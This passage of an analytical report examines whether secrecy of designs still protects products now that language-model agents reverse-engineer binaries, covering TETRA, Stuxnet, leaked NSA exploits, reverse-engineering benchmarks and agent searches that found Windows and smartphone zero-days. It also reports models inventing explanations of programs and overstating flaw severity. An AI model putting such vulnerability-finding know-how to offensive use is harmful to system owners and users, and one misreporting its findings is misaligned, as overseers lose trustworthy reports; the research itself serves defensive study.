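Most of the other flaws were in the protocol, which ETSI had published. Murgatroyd took this as a point in favour of secrecy, since those flaws had nothing to do with the hidden algorithms. Meijer and colleagues, however, noted that outsiders could have found one of the most severe flaws without knowing the ciphers, and speculated that TETRA's closed nature had discouraged them from looking. If they are right, keeping one part of the system secret reduced scrutiny of the rest.

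Midnight Blue has no hard evidence that anyone exploited these flaws, but eavesdropping on radio leaves no trace. ETSI's first response included a new set of ciphers, which it also kept secret. Murgatroyd said governments had strongly recommended this secrecy. In November 2023 ETSI decided to publish its algorithms. Murgatroyd and Midnight Blue both advised users who needed more protection in the meantime to add end-to-end encryption. The end-to-end encryption products were also proprietary, and Bokslag (2025) found that one variant deliberately cut a 128-bit key to 56 bits.

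### Stuxnet

An attacker who recovers a cipher can use that knowledge against every card or radio that relies on it. Sabotaging the machinery in one particular factory takes much more effort. The usual example is Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and was discovered in 2010. Press reports attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially acknowledged it.

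Stuxnet altered the programs in Siemens programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run machinery. It also interfered with Siemens's engineering software so that an engineer inspecting a controller would not see the added code. This required expert reverse engineering, but the controllers were ordinary commercial products that a well-funded team could buy and experiment on in private.

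Stuxnet's makers knew how the plant at Natanz had wired and programmed its controllers. They could not have learned this by buying a controller from a dealer, so somebody had supplied detailed intelligence about the plant. Falliere, O Murchu and Chien of the security company Symantec found in *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011) that the code checked for particular makes of motor drive running within a particular range of speeds before it did any damage. Ralph Langner, a German specialist in control systems, matched numbers in the code to the layout of the plant's centrifuges.

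The attackers also had to reach the control systems at Natanz, which had no direct connection to the internet. Stuxnet could travel on USB drives, and the Symantec analysts traced its spread back to five organisations with a presence in Iran. Stuxnet used four Windows flaws that had no fix, and it was digitally signed with certificates stolen from two Taiwanese companies.

Finally, the attack had to work without a rehearsal at the plant. The Symantec analysts concluded that the makers must have built a test installation with real industrial hardware. They estimated that the programming alone took five to ten core developers about six months. David Sanger reported in *The New York Times* in 2012 that the United States had tested the malware on similarly designed centrifuges that Libya had surrendered.

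Easier code analysis would have helped the attackers study the controllers and find flaws in Windows, but they would still have needed the plant's layout, a way inside and centrifuges to practise on. The 2026 warnings about AI and industrial controllers mostly concern work that an outsider could already do by studying a controller at a workbench.

### RAND's study of zero-days

Operations like Stuxnet rely on flaws staying unknown until the attackers are ready. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017), of the US research organisation RAND, measured how long flaws stay unknown. They obtained data on more than 200 zero-day exploits, covering 2002 to 2016, from a private group that had developed or acquired them. Some of the group's members had worked for governments.

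On average, 6.9 years passed between the group's discovery of a flaw and its public disclosure. A quarter of the flaws stayed undisclosed for less than a year and a half, and another quarter for more than nine and a half years. The group took a median of 22 days to build a working exploit once it had a usable flaw. In a typical year, outsiders discovered and disclosed only about 5.7% of the flaws in the group's stockpile.

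These figures come from a single skilled group, which chose its own targets and kept the flaws it could turn into exploits. Less capable teams would have been slower, and flaws that were easy to find may have become public before the group could use them. The 22 days exclude the time it took to find the flaw. The 5.7% includes only rediscoveries that became public, not any that rivals kept secret, so the true rate must be at least as high.

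The study is more relevant to secrecy about flaws than to secrecy about designs. Its sample mixed open and closed programs, and Ablon and Bogart found no characteristic that reliably predicted whether a flaw would have a long or short life. The study does suggest that faster tools would matter more for finding flaws than for building exploits. Skilled people already built exploits in weeks, so a tool that does it in hours saves them less than a month, while a tool that independently finds the same flaw could end years earlier the secrecy its holder relied on.

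### The 2017 leak and WannaCry

People without a state's skills could also obtain exploits that a state had already built. In August 2016 an unidentified group called the Shadow Brokers began releasing hacking tools, which outside experts and journalists traced to the NSA. The batch released on 14 April 2017 included EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Windows file sharing. *The Washington Post* reported that the NSA had used it for more than five years. The public still doesn't know how the tools got out, though most people who have written about the leak assume they were stolen.

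Microsoft had issued a fix in March, but many owners had not installed it. On 12 May the WannaCry ransomware used EternalBlue to spread between computers without any action by their users. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted around a third of the National Health Service trusts in England. The US and British governments later blamed North Korea, which would mean that one state had used another's exploit. The security company Proofpoint found that ordinary criminals had begun using EternalBlue before WannaCry appeared, to mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers.

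None of these attackers had to find the flaw or work out how to exploit it reliably. The leak did not give them everything the NSA had. WannaCry spread indiscriminately, attracted worldwide attention within hours and earned little ransom for the damage it did. Still, capable exploits were already reaching outsiders in 2017, so a small group that uses an advanced exploit in 2026 has not necessarily built it with AI.

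### Secrets that nobody broke

In the documented cases, secrecy often delayed discovery for years but seldom stopped a determined expert. MIFARE Classic's cipher stayed out of public view for about 13 years and TETRA's for more than 20, yet Midnight Blue alerted the authorities less than a year after it started work on TETRA. Much of the delay seems to have come from a shortage of people with the skill, money and motivation to try.

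Such a record is weak evidence of how often secrecy fails overall. Researchers who recover a design publish a paper, but those who give up usually publish nothing, and products that nobody examined don't appear in the record at all. Ten broken ciphers could be ten out of twelve secret ones or ten out of a thousand. TETRA's fourth cipher, TEA4, is a rare visible example of one that stayed secret after the others were recovered. Meijer and colleagues did not recover it, because hardly anyone used it and Motorola offered no firmware that contained it, so its secrecy was not tested.

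Unannounced breaks make designs appear to have stayed secret longer than they did. MIFARE clones from 2004 suggest that its design was secret for at most ten years, rather than the 13 on record, and an intelligence agency that had recovered the TETRA ciphers would have had good reason not to disclose it. The published dates show when the public learned a design, but attackers may have known it earlier.

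## Tests of whether models can understand programs without source code

Secret designs stayed secret mainly because few people had the skill and time to reverse-engineer them. Researchers can test whether language models can now do this by giving an agent a binary and checking what it works out. One such test is SRE-Bench, which Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*. The team included researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, and it tested both companies' models.

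### SRE-Bench

Reverse-engineering specialists spent more than 5,000 hours writing 19 programs, which average 16,900 lines of code. The programs in comparable earlier tests averaged between 36 and 526 lines. The specialists also wrote 44 protections against analysis, such as keeping parts of a program encrypted until they run. They compiled the programs in several ways, about half the time with protections, producing 262 binaries. Each binary has six automatically graded tasks, for a total of 1,572.

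The tasks depend on the kind of program. Each game hides six features that never appear in normal play, and the agent has to find them in the code and submit a list of moves that triggers them. The file compressors can only compress, so the agent has to write a program that restores the original files exactly. The malware is a harmless imitation, and the agent has to write a tool that removes every trace of it without damaging the user's files. The firmware runs on a simulated chip, and the agent has to gain more and more control over the chip.

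The network tasks resemble the example of the phone app that opens the office door. The agent gets the client side of the system and a few partial recordings of its traffic, but not the server's program. It has to work out the protocol well enough to complete a full exchange with a live server.

### Why the programs are unpublished

A model trained on public code may recognise a program instead of analysing it. Even a rough idea of a program's purpose makes it easier to analyse, so a test built from open-source software could overstate how well a model would analyse a product it has never seen. Spence and colleagues therefore keep their programs private and test other researchers' models on request.

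They measured the effect with three file compressors, each compiled in eight versions without protections. The first was a new program of about 1,100 lines. GPT-5.6 Sol and the older GPT-5.5, both from OpenAI, solved all eight versions for an average of no more than $1.60. The second was a widely used public compressor with about 200 lines changed. Both models again solved every version, in about ten minutes and for less than $3 each. The third was the full-size private compressor from SRE-Bench. GPT-5.6 Sol solved seven of its eight versions and GPT-5.5 solved three. Each attempt took about an hour and a half and cost between $24 and $32.

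The private compressor was also more complex than the public one, with its own error correction, so recognition may not explain the whole difference. But many closed products contain open-source parts, and a model may analyze those parts quickly because it recognizes them.

Puzzles from hacking competitions carry a similar risk because people often post the solutions online. In these puzzles, players have to extract a hidden piece of text, called the flag, from a program. In *Reveree*, Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked models for the flags without giving them the programs. Claude Opus 4.7 produced the exact flag for two of 27 puzzles from picoCTF, a competition for school students. No model produced the exact flag for any of the 61 harder puzzles from a second collection, NYU-CTF.

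The researchers then renamed the harder puzzles that GPT-5 had already solved, and it solved only 70% of them again. Some of that drop may be chance, because the models had one try at each puzzle, and a model can fail a puzzle it solved before even if nothing has changed.

### The first five models

Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026), the public ranking, covered five models on 1 September 2026: GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, xAI's Grok 4.5 and the open-weight Chinese model GLM-5.2. Spence and colleagues later added three more, and the table gives their results for all eight under the same public conditions. The scores exclude runs that the model refused or that failed because the material exceeded its working memory.

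| Model | Binaries graded, of 262 | Average share of tasks completed | Binaries fully solved | Cost per binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 254 | 61.4% | 31.5% | $42.50 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 256 | 31.8% | 12.5% | $23.60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 262 | 17.0% | 3.8% | $17.80 |
| Grok 4.5 | 218 | 7.6% | 0.9% | $13.50 |
| GLM-5.2 | 262 | 3.4% | 0% | $26.60 |
| *Added later* | | | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 181 | 92.4% | 82.3% | $13.50 |
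| Claude Fable 5.1 | 223 | 43.0% | 26.9% | $34.70 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 262 | 14.2% | 0.8% | $0.50 |

The best of the original five, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed an average of 61.4% of the tasks per binary and all six tasks on 31.5% of binaries. The second figure is 80 of 254 graded binaries, many of which are versions of the same program, although the project page of DAPLab, a Columbia University laboratory, gives it as a share of programs.

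An attacker seldom needs a full solution. GPT-5.6 Sol did not fully solve any game, but it found more than half of the hidden features on average. Apart from a handful of firmware binaries, it did best on the network protocols, fully solving 66% of the network binaries, according to Vals AI. A program on the customer's side can therefore reveal a good deal about the rules a server follows.

The open-weight GLM-5.2 earned nothing at all on 83% of binaries, although only GPT-5.6 Sol cost more per binary among the original five.

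### GPT-6 Astra and the two set-ups

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In the announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, it reported that the model solved 88.0% of SRE-Bench when it had one try at each binary and 99.2% when it had four. GPT-5.6 Sol had managed 55.9% with one try and 68.7% with four. Its 55.9% is far above the 31.5% in the table for the same model and binaries.

The difference comes from how the researchers ran the model. In the public set-up, every model worked inside the same simple agent program, with its maker's safeguards against misuse switched on and a limit of 500 steps and six hours. For the higher figures, GPT-5.6 Sol worked inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with no safeguards and no budget limit. The agent program, safeguards and limits all changed together, so the results do not show how much each contributed.

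Scores also depend heavily on how much reasoning a model does. Spence and colleagues report that, without safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 5.8% of binaries in one attempt at medium effort and 55.8% at maximum effort. OpenAI publishes each model's best score across effort levels.

The 31.5% and 88.0% rates come from different set-ups, so the gap between them doesn't measure the progress from one model to the next. Without safeguards, the one-attempt rate rose from about 56% to 88%. In the public set-up it rose from 31.5% to 82.3%, but Astra's safeguards often led it to refuse, and the researchers could grade only 181 of its 262 runs. The graded runs included no games or firmware binaries. Games were Astra's weakest category without safeguards, so 82.3% probably overstates its success rate. Counting every ungraded run as a failure gives 57%.

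OpenAI's comparison table mixes the two set-ups, listing Astra's 88.0% beside Claude Opus 5's 12.5%, which matches the public result. The newer Claude Opus 5.5, running without safeguards in Anthropic's coding agent, solved 82.1% in one attempt and 98.1% within four. Its one-attempt rate was 76.3% before the researchers added a sentence explaining how they would grade the malware clean-up.

The 99.2% figure counts a binary as solved if at least one of four answers was right, according to a marking program that the agent could not see. For 69 of the 262 binaries, Astra produced both right and wrong answers, and someone studying a real product would have to tell them apart. That is easy for a file format, because one can compress a file and see whether the new program restores it. It is harder for a game feature that gives no sign when it is triggered.

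Astra's runs in the public set-up cost $13.50 and took 18 minutes on average. That is a small fraction of the $3,000 assumed for understanding the firmware in the door-controller example. But the $13.50 covers only using the model on a task that people had already prepared, and large commercial products can contain millions of lines of code. Customers also cannot get the version without safeguards.

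### Where agents get stuck

A score does not show where an agent failed. Benkraouda and colleagues divided reverse engineering into eight stages, from identifying the file type to producing the flag, and tracked nine models through these stages on their set of 88 puzzles. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, solved 62% of the puzzles.

On the harder puzzles, agents worked out which parts of the program controlled which in 54% of both successful and unsuccessful runs. They recognised the program's central algorithm in 76% of successful runs and 46% of unsuccessful ones, and worked out what a correct input had to satisfy in 49% and 19%, respectively. The failing agents could usually break the program into its parts but did not understand what they found. They tended to reread the same code, while successful agents moved on to writing a program that would produce the answer.

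A second language model judged whether an agent had understood something. In a check of 15 runs, it agreed with a human expert on 53 of 60 judgements and was stricter than the expert on most of the other seven.

Giving the models larger budgets, more rounds of work or instructions not to give up turned only 10–15% of their failures into successes. Benkraouda and colleagues conclude that the models lacked competence rather than resources. The SRE-Bench results suggest that this limit depends on the model and the budget. Benkraouda and colleagues raised the budget from $3 to $5 per puzzle, whereas the SRE-Bench runs of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards cost about $39 each on average. More reasoning improved that model's results almost tenfold.

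Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with programs that encrypt data. For *CREBench*, they wrote their own versions of 48 standard ciphers and built 432 challenges from them. The agent had to name the cipher, extract the key, write a program that encrypted data in the same way, and recover a secret input, with each step worth 25 points. Even weak models earned some points for the first two steps, but scores fell sharply on the third and especially the fourth.

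GPT-5.4, the best of eight models, scored 64 out of 100 with three attempts per challenge and recovered the secret input in 59% of challenges. A team of three human experts scored 92, with two hours for each challenge. The experts worked only on the 48 challenges with the most heavily disguised code, while the model's score covers all 432, so the comparison probably understates the experts' lead. On the other hand, the model could take only 30 steps per attempt, and GPT-5.4 is older than the models that did best on SRE-Bench.

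The experts found keys easily but had trouble identifying the ciphers, partly because little public information exists about some of them. Obscure ciphers therefore slowed people down even when their designs were public.

### People working with models

An attacker or an owner may use a model as an assistant instead of leaving it to work alone. *Decompiling the Synergy*, which Basque, Doria and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, tested how much this helps. The 48 participants were 24 self-described experts, who reported an average of six years of experience, and 24 self-described novices, who reported an average of two.

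Each participant studied two programs of fewer than 500 lines. One imitated a server with its own network protocol, and the other stored encrypted files for several users. Participants had to explain in writing how someone could read a protected file. They used IDA Pro, a commercial reverse-engineering tool, and could not run the programs. For one of the two programs, chosen at random, they could also ask a language model to summarise a routine, suggest names, look for flaws or answer questions. The models were from 2024, and the default was GPT-4o.

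The study mainly measured how many points for understanding a person earned per minute. With a model's help, the novices' rate rose by about 98%, from 0.04 to 0.07 points a minute, and the researchers found no significant difference between these novices and the experts. The experts gained almost nothing from the model's help. However, the paper elsewhere gives 0.06 points a minute for novices without help, which would make their improvement much smaller. Finding no significant difference between two groups of 24 also does not prove that they were equally good.

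The experts' overall result combines two opposite effects. With a model, they got through four routines containing well-known algorithms more than twice as fast, but they spent far longer on two that the researchers had designed for the test. The people with the highest rates usually consulted the model when they first opened a routine and then moved on. Names that participants chose themselves were associated with better understanding, but names that the model filled in were not.

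Help for novices matters more here than help for experts, because secrecy relied on a shortage of specialists. But these novices already had some training, and the researchers recruited most participants through their own contacts, so the results provide little evidence about what a complete beginner could do.

### The same programs without people

By October 2026 several newer models could do the whole job alone. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the two programs from the earlier study, scored their explanations out of seven, and compared the results with those of the ten people who had earned the most points per minute on each program.

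On the server program, the ten people averaged 6.7 points. GPT-5.5 Pro averaged 6.8, and Claude Opus 4.8 and the open-weight Kimi K3 each averaged 6.6. On the file program, the people averaged 5.5 and the three models between 6.0 and 6.2. For each model, the researchers could rule out that it was more than one point worse than the people. The models took about 11 minutes per program, while the people took 75 minutes on the server program and 47 on the file program.

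Kimi K3's result shows that anyone can download a model of this standard, although running it requires many specialised processors. The other five open-weight models did much worse with the same tools. In most of the runs that earned no points, the model barely looked at the program and then invented an explanation.

These results are less conclusive than they look. The earlier paper explained how both programs worked and was public by February 2026, so the newer models may have been trained on it. The results also cover only two programs, both tiny compared with those in SRE-Bench, on which GPT-5.5 did poorly.

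The successful agents' approach may not suit large programs. People kept returning to routines and revising their ideas about them, while the agents collected code from all over the program and rarely looked at any of it twice. That works as long as all the code fits into the model's working memory. Doria and colleagues checked whether the decompiled code of 4,000 real programs would fit into a memory of one million tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. It was too long for 1.9% to 39.1% of programs, depending on the group. With those programs, an agent has to choose what to read and keep track of what it has learned.

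### How much the source code adds

Doria and colleagues also measured how much worse a model performs when it works from a decompiler's output instead of the source code. They altered the reverse-engineering tool to return a routine's original source code instead of the decompiled version, and changed nothing else.

Access to source code raised the nine models' average score, out of seven, by 0.80 points on the server program and 0.58 on the file program, much less than choosing a better model did. For the three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google combined, the change was not statistically significant, but source code may still have helped them. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 were already close to full marks on the server program, so they had little room to improve, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro must have improved by more than two points to produce the reported average.

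How the code was presented to a model sometimes mattered more than whether the model had source code. Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a single graphics processor, averaged 3.2 points on the server program when it had to fetch the code piece by piece. When the researchers gave it all the decompiled code at once, it averaged 6.8, as good as the best people. The model could understand the program but was poor at using the tools, so a criminal with a better agent program might get more out of it than one would expect from the lower score. Its score on the file program did not improve as much.

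SRE-Bench, by Spence and colleagues, tested models on larger programs. A binary sometimes still contains the names of its routines, and the benchmark included versions with and without them. Removing the names lowered the scores of the four weakest models by 50–71% and those of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 by 10–15%, but did not lower GPT-6 Astra's. Deliberate protections roughly halved GPT-5.6 Sol's score but made almost no difference to Astra's.

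Some changes that trouble human analysts hardly affected the stronger models. One was compiler optimisation, which rearranges a program to make it faster. DAPLab takes this as a sign that agents match patterns instead of reasoning about what the code does. That explanation fits the weaker models, which depended heavily on names, better than it fits Astra, which did as well without them.

### Understanding a program and finding a flaw in it

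An agent could describe the door controller perfectly, including its message format and its check of the expiry date, and still miss the malformed message that crashes it. To find that flaw, the agent would have to think of an input the programmers had not considered and work out what the code does with it. Conversely, a testing tool that sends the controller millions of random messages may find the crash without understanding the program.

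Spence and colleagues left the writing of exploits out of SRE-Bench so that a high score would reflect only skill at reverse engineering. The firmware tasks come close to an attack, since the agent has to take control of the device, but the specialists designed a route to full control and confirmed that it worked. When an agent searches a real product, there may be nothing to find, and no marking program signals when to stop.

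In the NDSS study, Basque and colleagues found that participants who asked the model to look for flaws more often tended to understand the program less well. After the model suggested a memory flaw that did not exist, three participants reported it and spent more than three times as long as average on the routines in question. One expert called the model "really good for code understanding, not good for finding complex vulnerabilities". That comment was about the models of 2024, and newer ones have since found flaws in real products.

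OpenAI also ran Astra without safeguards on two tests of turning a known flaw into a working exploit. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, where it had no time limit. These tests use different targets from SRE-Bench, so the scores do not show whether writing exploits is harder than the skill SRE-Bench tests. Neither test required Astra to find the flaw first, as an attacker must with a closed product whose flaws nobody has published.

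## Searches for unknown flaws in closed products

Language-model agents have found previously unpublished flaws in products whose source code they could not see. The best-documented search covers parts of Windows. In *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries*, Lee, Kim and Zhang (2026) built an agent called SLYP to find flaws in commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) software and compared it with two general coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

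### The Windows test set

Windows runs many background services with more privileges than ordinary programs have. Programs send them requests through the Component Object Model (COM), which presents each service as a set of objects with functions that other programs can call. Many services handle several requests at once. If two requests use the same memory and neither has to wait for the other, the first may release the memory while the second is still using it. Programmers call this a race condition. An attacker who already runs a program on the computer may be able to exploit this to gain the service's privileges, so these flaws are more useful to an intruder who already has access than to one trying to get it.

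The researchers favoured services that nobody seemed to have examined before. They chose ten services and took every object that an ordinary user could start and whose interface they could recover. This gave 20 objects with 379 entry functions, of which 64 were vulnerable. All the agents got the same instructions. SLYP used the same model as Codex in one comparison and the same model as Claude Code in another.

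| Agent | Model | Vulnerable functions found, of 64 | False alarms | Cases confirmed by a crash, of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLYP | GPT-5.4 | 64 | 2 | 23 |
| SLYP | Claude Opus 4.6 | 64 | 4 | 27 |
| SLYP without its special tools | GPT-5.4 | 62 | 6 | 2 |
| SLYP without its special tools | Claude Opus 4.6 | 59 | 10 | 1 |
| Codex, default | GPT-5.4 | 61 | 5 | 0 |
| Codex with SLYP's tools | GPT-5.4 | 64 | 7 | 22 |
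| Claude Code, default | Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 17 | 0 |
| Claude Code with SLYP's tools | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62 | 4 | 26 |
| Best conventional analyser | none | 35 | 216 | not tested |

The conventional analyser uses fixed rules to find race conditions in COM objects. Lee and colleagues had to rebuild it because the original was hard to obtain. At its most sensitive setting, the rebuilt version found 35 of the vulnerable functions, and about six in seven of its warnings were false. Even Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model they tried in SLYP, found 42 and raised seven false alarms.

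SLYP's perfect score does not show that it found every flaw, because the 64 functions are only those that at least one of the three agents found, plus some that other researchers had reported independently. The researchers also ran each agent three times and counted only its best run on each object. Someone hunting for unknown flaws cannot tell which run was the best, and would have to check the reports from all three.

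Windows is also less obscure than many closed products. Microsoft publishes debug symbols, which are files that restore the names of many routines, and SLYP used them. The maker of an industrial controller may not publish such files.

### What the specialised tools changed

The default agents could already read decompiled code. SLYP added three sets of tools. The first traced connections through the binary, including calls whose destination the decompiler does not show because the program looks it up in a table. The second retrieved information from Windows about how to start each service and which requests it accepts. The third compiled and ran the agent's test programs and reported whether the service crashed.

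These tools helped find flaws but were not essential, since Codex found 61 functions without them. Claude Code gained the most, going from 49 functions to 62, while its false alarms fell from 17 to four.

The default agents confirmed none of the flaws because they had no way to run a test. When the researchers gave them only the tool for compiling and running test programs, each agent confirmed 13 of the 40 cases. With the full set of tools, Codex confirmed 22 and Claude Code 26, almost as many as SLYP did with the same models. The model still mattered, since Haiku 4.5 confirmed only five cases with the full set. SLYP's best rate was 67.5%, but each case started from a report that already identified one or two vulnerable functions, so this is not the success rate of a complete search.

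Specialists therefore still did an important part of the work by writing the tools, but they had to do it only once. SLYP and its tools total about 28,600 lines of code. To move from Windows services to the core of the operating system, the researchers changed the instructions, dropped the COM-specific tools and reused the rest. In the cost model, much of the expense of understanding Windows became a fixed cost that they could spread over many searches.

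The project found 39 zero-days, 31 in Windows services and eight in the operating system's core. Twenty-three have received CVE identifiers, the reference numbers in a public catalogue of known flaws. Microsoft classed one of the 39 as a duplicate. Microsoft paid $203,000 in rewards, or about $5,200 per flaw. That is a modest sum for specialists' time but may be attractive when an agent works through an object in half an hour. Lee and colleagues report that the searches used about three million tokens per object but don't give the cost in dollars, so the profit is unknown.

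SLYP triggers crashes but does not develop them into exploits. Microsoft confirmed that the flaws cross security boundaries, but the paper does not show how many of them an attacker could exploit reliably.

### Mythos Preview's closed targets

Carlini and colleagues searched a wider range of closed products with Mythos Preview but published much less about them. They had the model reconstruct source code from the binary, then ran it repeatedly on that code, as in their open-source searches. They worked offline and followed the rules of the makers' bounty programmes.

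In closed browsers and operating systems, they found flaws that could take servers down remotely and combinations of flaws that gave a user more control over a desktop computer than the system allows. They also found flaws in phone firmware that let them take full control of smartphones. Their April 2026 account omits the products' names, how many they searched and what the work cost. At the time, none of the flaws was both fixed and public.

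Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints of two documents about these findings. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one letter of the file changes the code. Once Anthropic releases the documents, anyone can confirm that they already existed in April, but until then the fingerprints provide no evidence about the flaws.

In October, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) described five attacks on widely used products. The effects and fixes in the table come from The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws* (2026).

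| Product | Effect of the attack | Fix | Source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | Crashes certain servers over the network | April 2026 | Closed |
| Safari | Lets a website read data from other sites the user has signed in to | 29 June | Engine is open |
| Linux | Takes full control of certain servers over the network | 15 October | Open |
| Chrome | Runs code on a Mac after a visit to a web page | 20 October | Mostly open |
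| Android | Copies data from a locked phone over a cable | Fixed, according to Anthropic | Mostly open |

It is unclear whether any of these five flaws are among those from April. Anthropic attributes them to an unreleased research model, not to Mythos Preview. The Windows flaw resembles the server flaws in the April account, but its public record doesn't name a finder. Only the Windows flaw is in a clearly closed product, so the October results are better evidence of the models' skill than of the value of secrecy.

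Outsiders can check part of Anthropic's account because Apple and Google credit Anthropic and Claude for particular fixes, as The Hacker News notes. Anthropic says the work needed little human involvement but does not break down what people did at each step, so readers can't tell how much of each attack the model built alone.

The Linux attack got past the layered defences that had stopped Mythos Preview's remote attacks about six months earlier, at least on servers with a particular networking feature switched on.

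### The price of a discovery

Carlini and colleagues give costs for some of their open-source searches. They ran Mythos Preview about 1,000 times on OpenBSD for a total of under $20,000. The runs produced several dozen findings. The most serious was the 27-year-old flaw, which lets an outsider crash a machine over the network. The run that found it cost less than $50.

That $50 is not the price of such a discovery, because nobody knew in advance which run would succeed. If each run costs *c* and finds a flaw of this kind with probability *q*, the average cost of finding one is

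*c* / *q*

If *c* is $20 and *q* is 1 in 1,000, this comes to $20,000. Someone with $50 could afford two or three average runs, with about a 0.25% chance of success.

If the runs are independent, spending $20,000 on 1,000 of them will find nothing of this kind 37% of the time, and a 95% chance of success takes about 3,000 runs, or $60,000. The value of *q* is very uncertain because it rests on a single success. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180, which puts the average cost between $3,600 and $790,000. If the several dozen lesser findings also count as discoveries, the cost falls to a few hundred dollars each.

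Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, the video library, cost roughly $10,000. They revealed important flaws, including a 16-year-old one that Carlini and colleagues think would be hard to exploit.

An attacker deciding whether to search a product should therefore compare the expected gain with the cost of the whole search, including failed runs. In the door-controller example, raising the assumed cost of finding and exploiting a flaw from $5,000 to $20,000 would bring the total to $23,000, still less than half of the $50,000 expected gain. But the OpenBSD search found a way to crash the system, not to break into it, and the agent had the source code. There is no comparable cost figure for searching a closed product.

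### False alarms and memory errors

A model can report a flaw that doesn't exist, and checking reports takes time. Memory errors are the easiest to check because software such as AddressSanitizer can stop a program when it misuses memory, which shows whether the reported error occurs. According to Carlini and colleagues, all 112 reports from the older Claude Opus 4.6 that Anthropic sent to Firefox's developers described real flaws.

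Secrecy makes this check a little harder, though good tools can evidently overcome the difficulty. AddressSanitizer normally has to be built into a program when it is compiled, which requires the source code. For closed programs, researchers have to use debuggers and tools that watch the program from outside. Lee and colleagues turned on a Windows feature that halts the system when a program misuses certain memory.

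Zheng, Jana and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, tried to reduce false alarms before the test as well. Their system looks only for out-of-bounds errors, in which a program reads or writes beyond the memory set aside for a piece of data. Conventional analysis first traces how outside data could travel through the binary to a risky operation, and discards any route on which it can't show that the data arrives. A language model then follows each remaining route and assesses whether the program checks the data properly. Finally, other agents run the program to see whether the error occurs.

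Veritas found 90% of the known flaws in its test set. The researchers exhaustively checked 623 of its candidates and found no false alarms, but they found two in samples of its other results. Veritas also found a new flaw in software from Apple's ecosystem, and the flaw received a CVE identifier. These results apply to one kind of memory error.

### Flaws that do not crash

Suppose the door controller opens for any card that expired in 2000. That could be a serious mistake, or the maker could have added it on purpose for installers. The program runs normally in both cases, and a tester can tell which it is only by knowing what the maker intended. Programmers call such a mistake a logic bug, in which the program breaks a rule it should follow, often one that nobody has written down.

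Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), published on 2 December, tested how well models find such bugs. The test used 21 known bugs from four open-source projects, mostly the database SQLite and an image library. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, the model, Claude Mythos 5, received the source code from before the fix and had three attempts at each bug, with up to 1,000 test inputs per attempt. It succeeded if one of its inputs made the old version behave differently from the fixed version.

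When the model had to work out the rules the code should follow, agentic code review found 11 of the 21 bugs. Writing informal proofs that the code was correct, and seeing where the proofs failed, found eight. Two methods that combined the model with conventional testing tools found none. Much of the difficulty was in knowing what the program should do. When the researchers told the model which rule the code was supposed to follow, code review found 20 bugs and informal proofs found all 21.

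Newer models found more bugs. With code review and no hints, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15.

The test was easier than a real search because a fixed version existed for comparison. When a logic bug is unknown, somebody has to decide without a fixed version whether the behaviour is wrong. The researchers also found new bugs outside the test set, including some in macOS, part of Linux and the compiler for the Rust programming language.

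All 21 test bugs came with source code, whose names and comments often reveal what the programmer intended. A decompiler can't restore those names and comments, so keeping the source secret may hide logic bugs better than it hides memory errors, though no one seems to have tested this directly. Some rules are still obvious from a product's purpose, such as the rule that a login page should keep out unauthorized users, and Mythos Preview found several ways around logins in web applications.

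### Reports from a large search

Very large searches can leave many reports unchecked, as Anthropic's open-source programme shows. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a "candidate" as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude produces, before anyone has assessed it. On 2 November there were 37,966 candidates, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 6,009 (94.2%) valid.

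The 94.2% figure does not apply to the other 31,590 candidates. Anthropic gives priority to reports that appear most serious, so the reviewed ones are not a random sample. The security company VulnCheck is sceptical of the figure even for the reviewed reports. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), it points to about 1,654 findings marked as duplicates and 419 that Anthropic withdrew, and asks how the percentage accounts for them. A duplicate can be a real flaw without being a new discovery.

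Developers can reject a much larger share of reports that have had no outside review. According to VulnCheck, an Anthropic scanning service leaves the checking of its reports to developers, and the developers of the data-transfer tool curl judged that 19 of the service's 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. Some of the 19 may still describe ordinary bugs.

Models also have to rate how serious a flaw is. In April, Anthropic's contractors gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of 198 reports. VulnCheck says Anthropic later acknowledged that Claude had rated flaws as more severe than outside reviewers did. Like false alarms, wrong ratings are a bigger problem for defenders than for attackers.

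### The missing comparison

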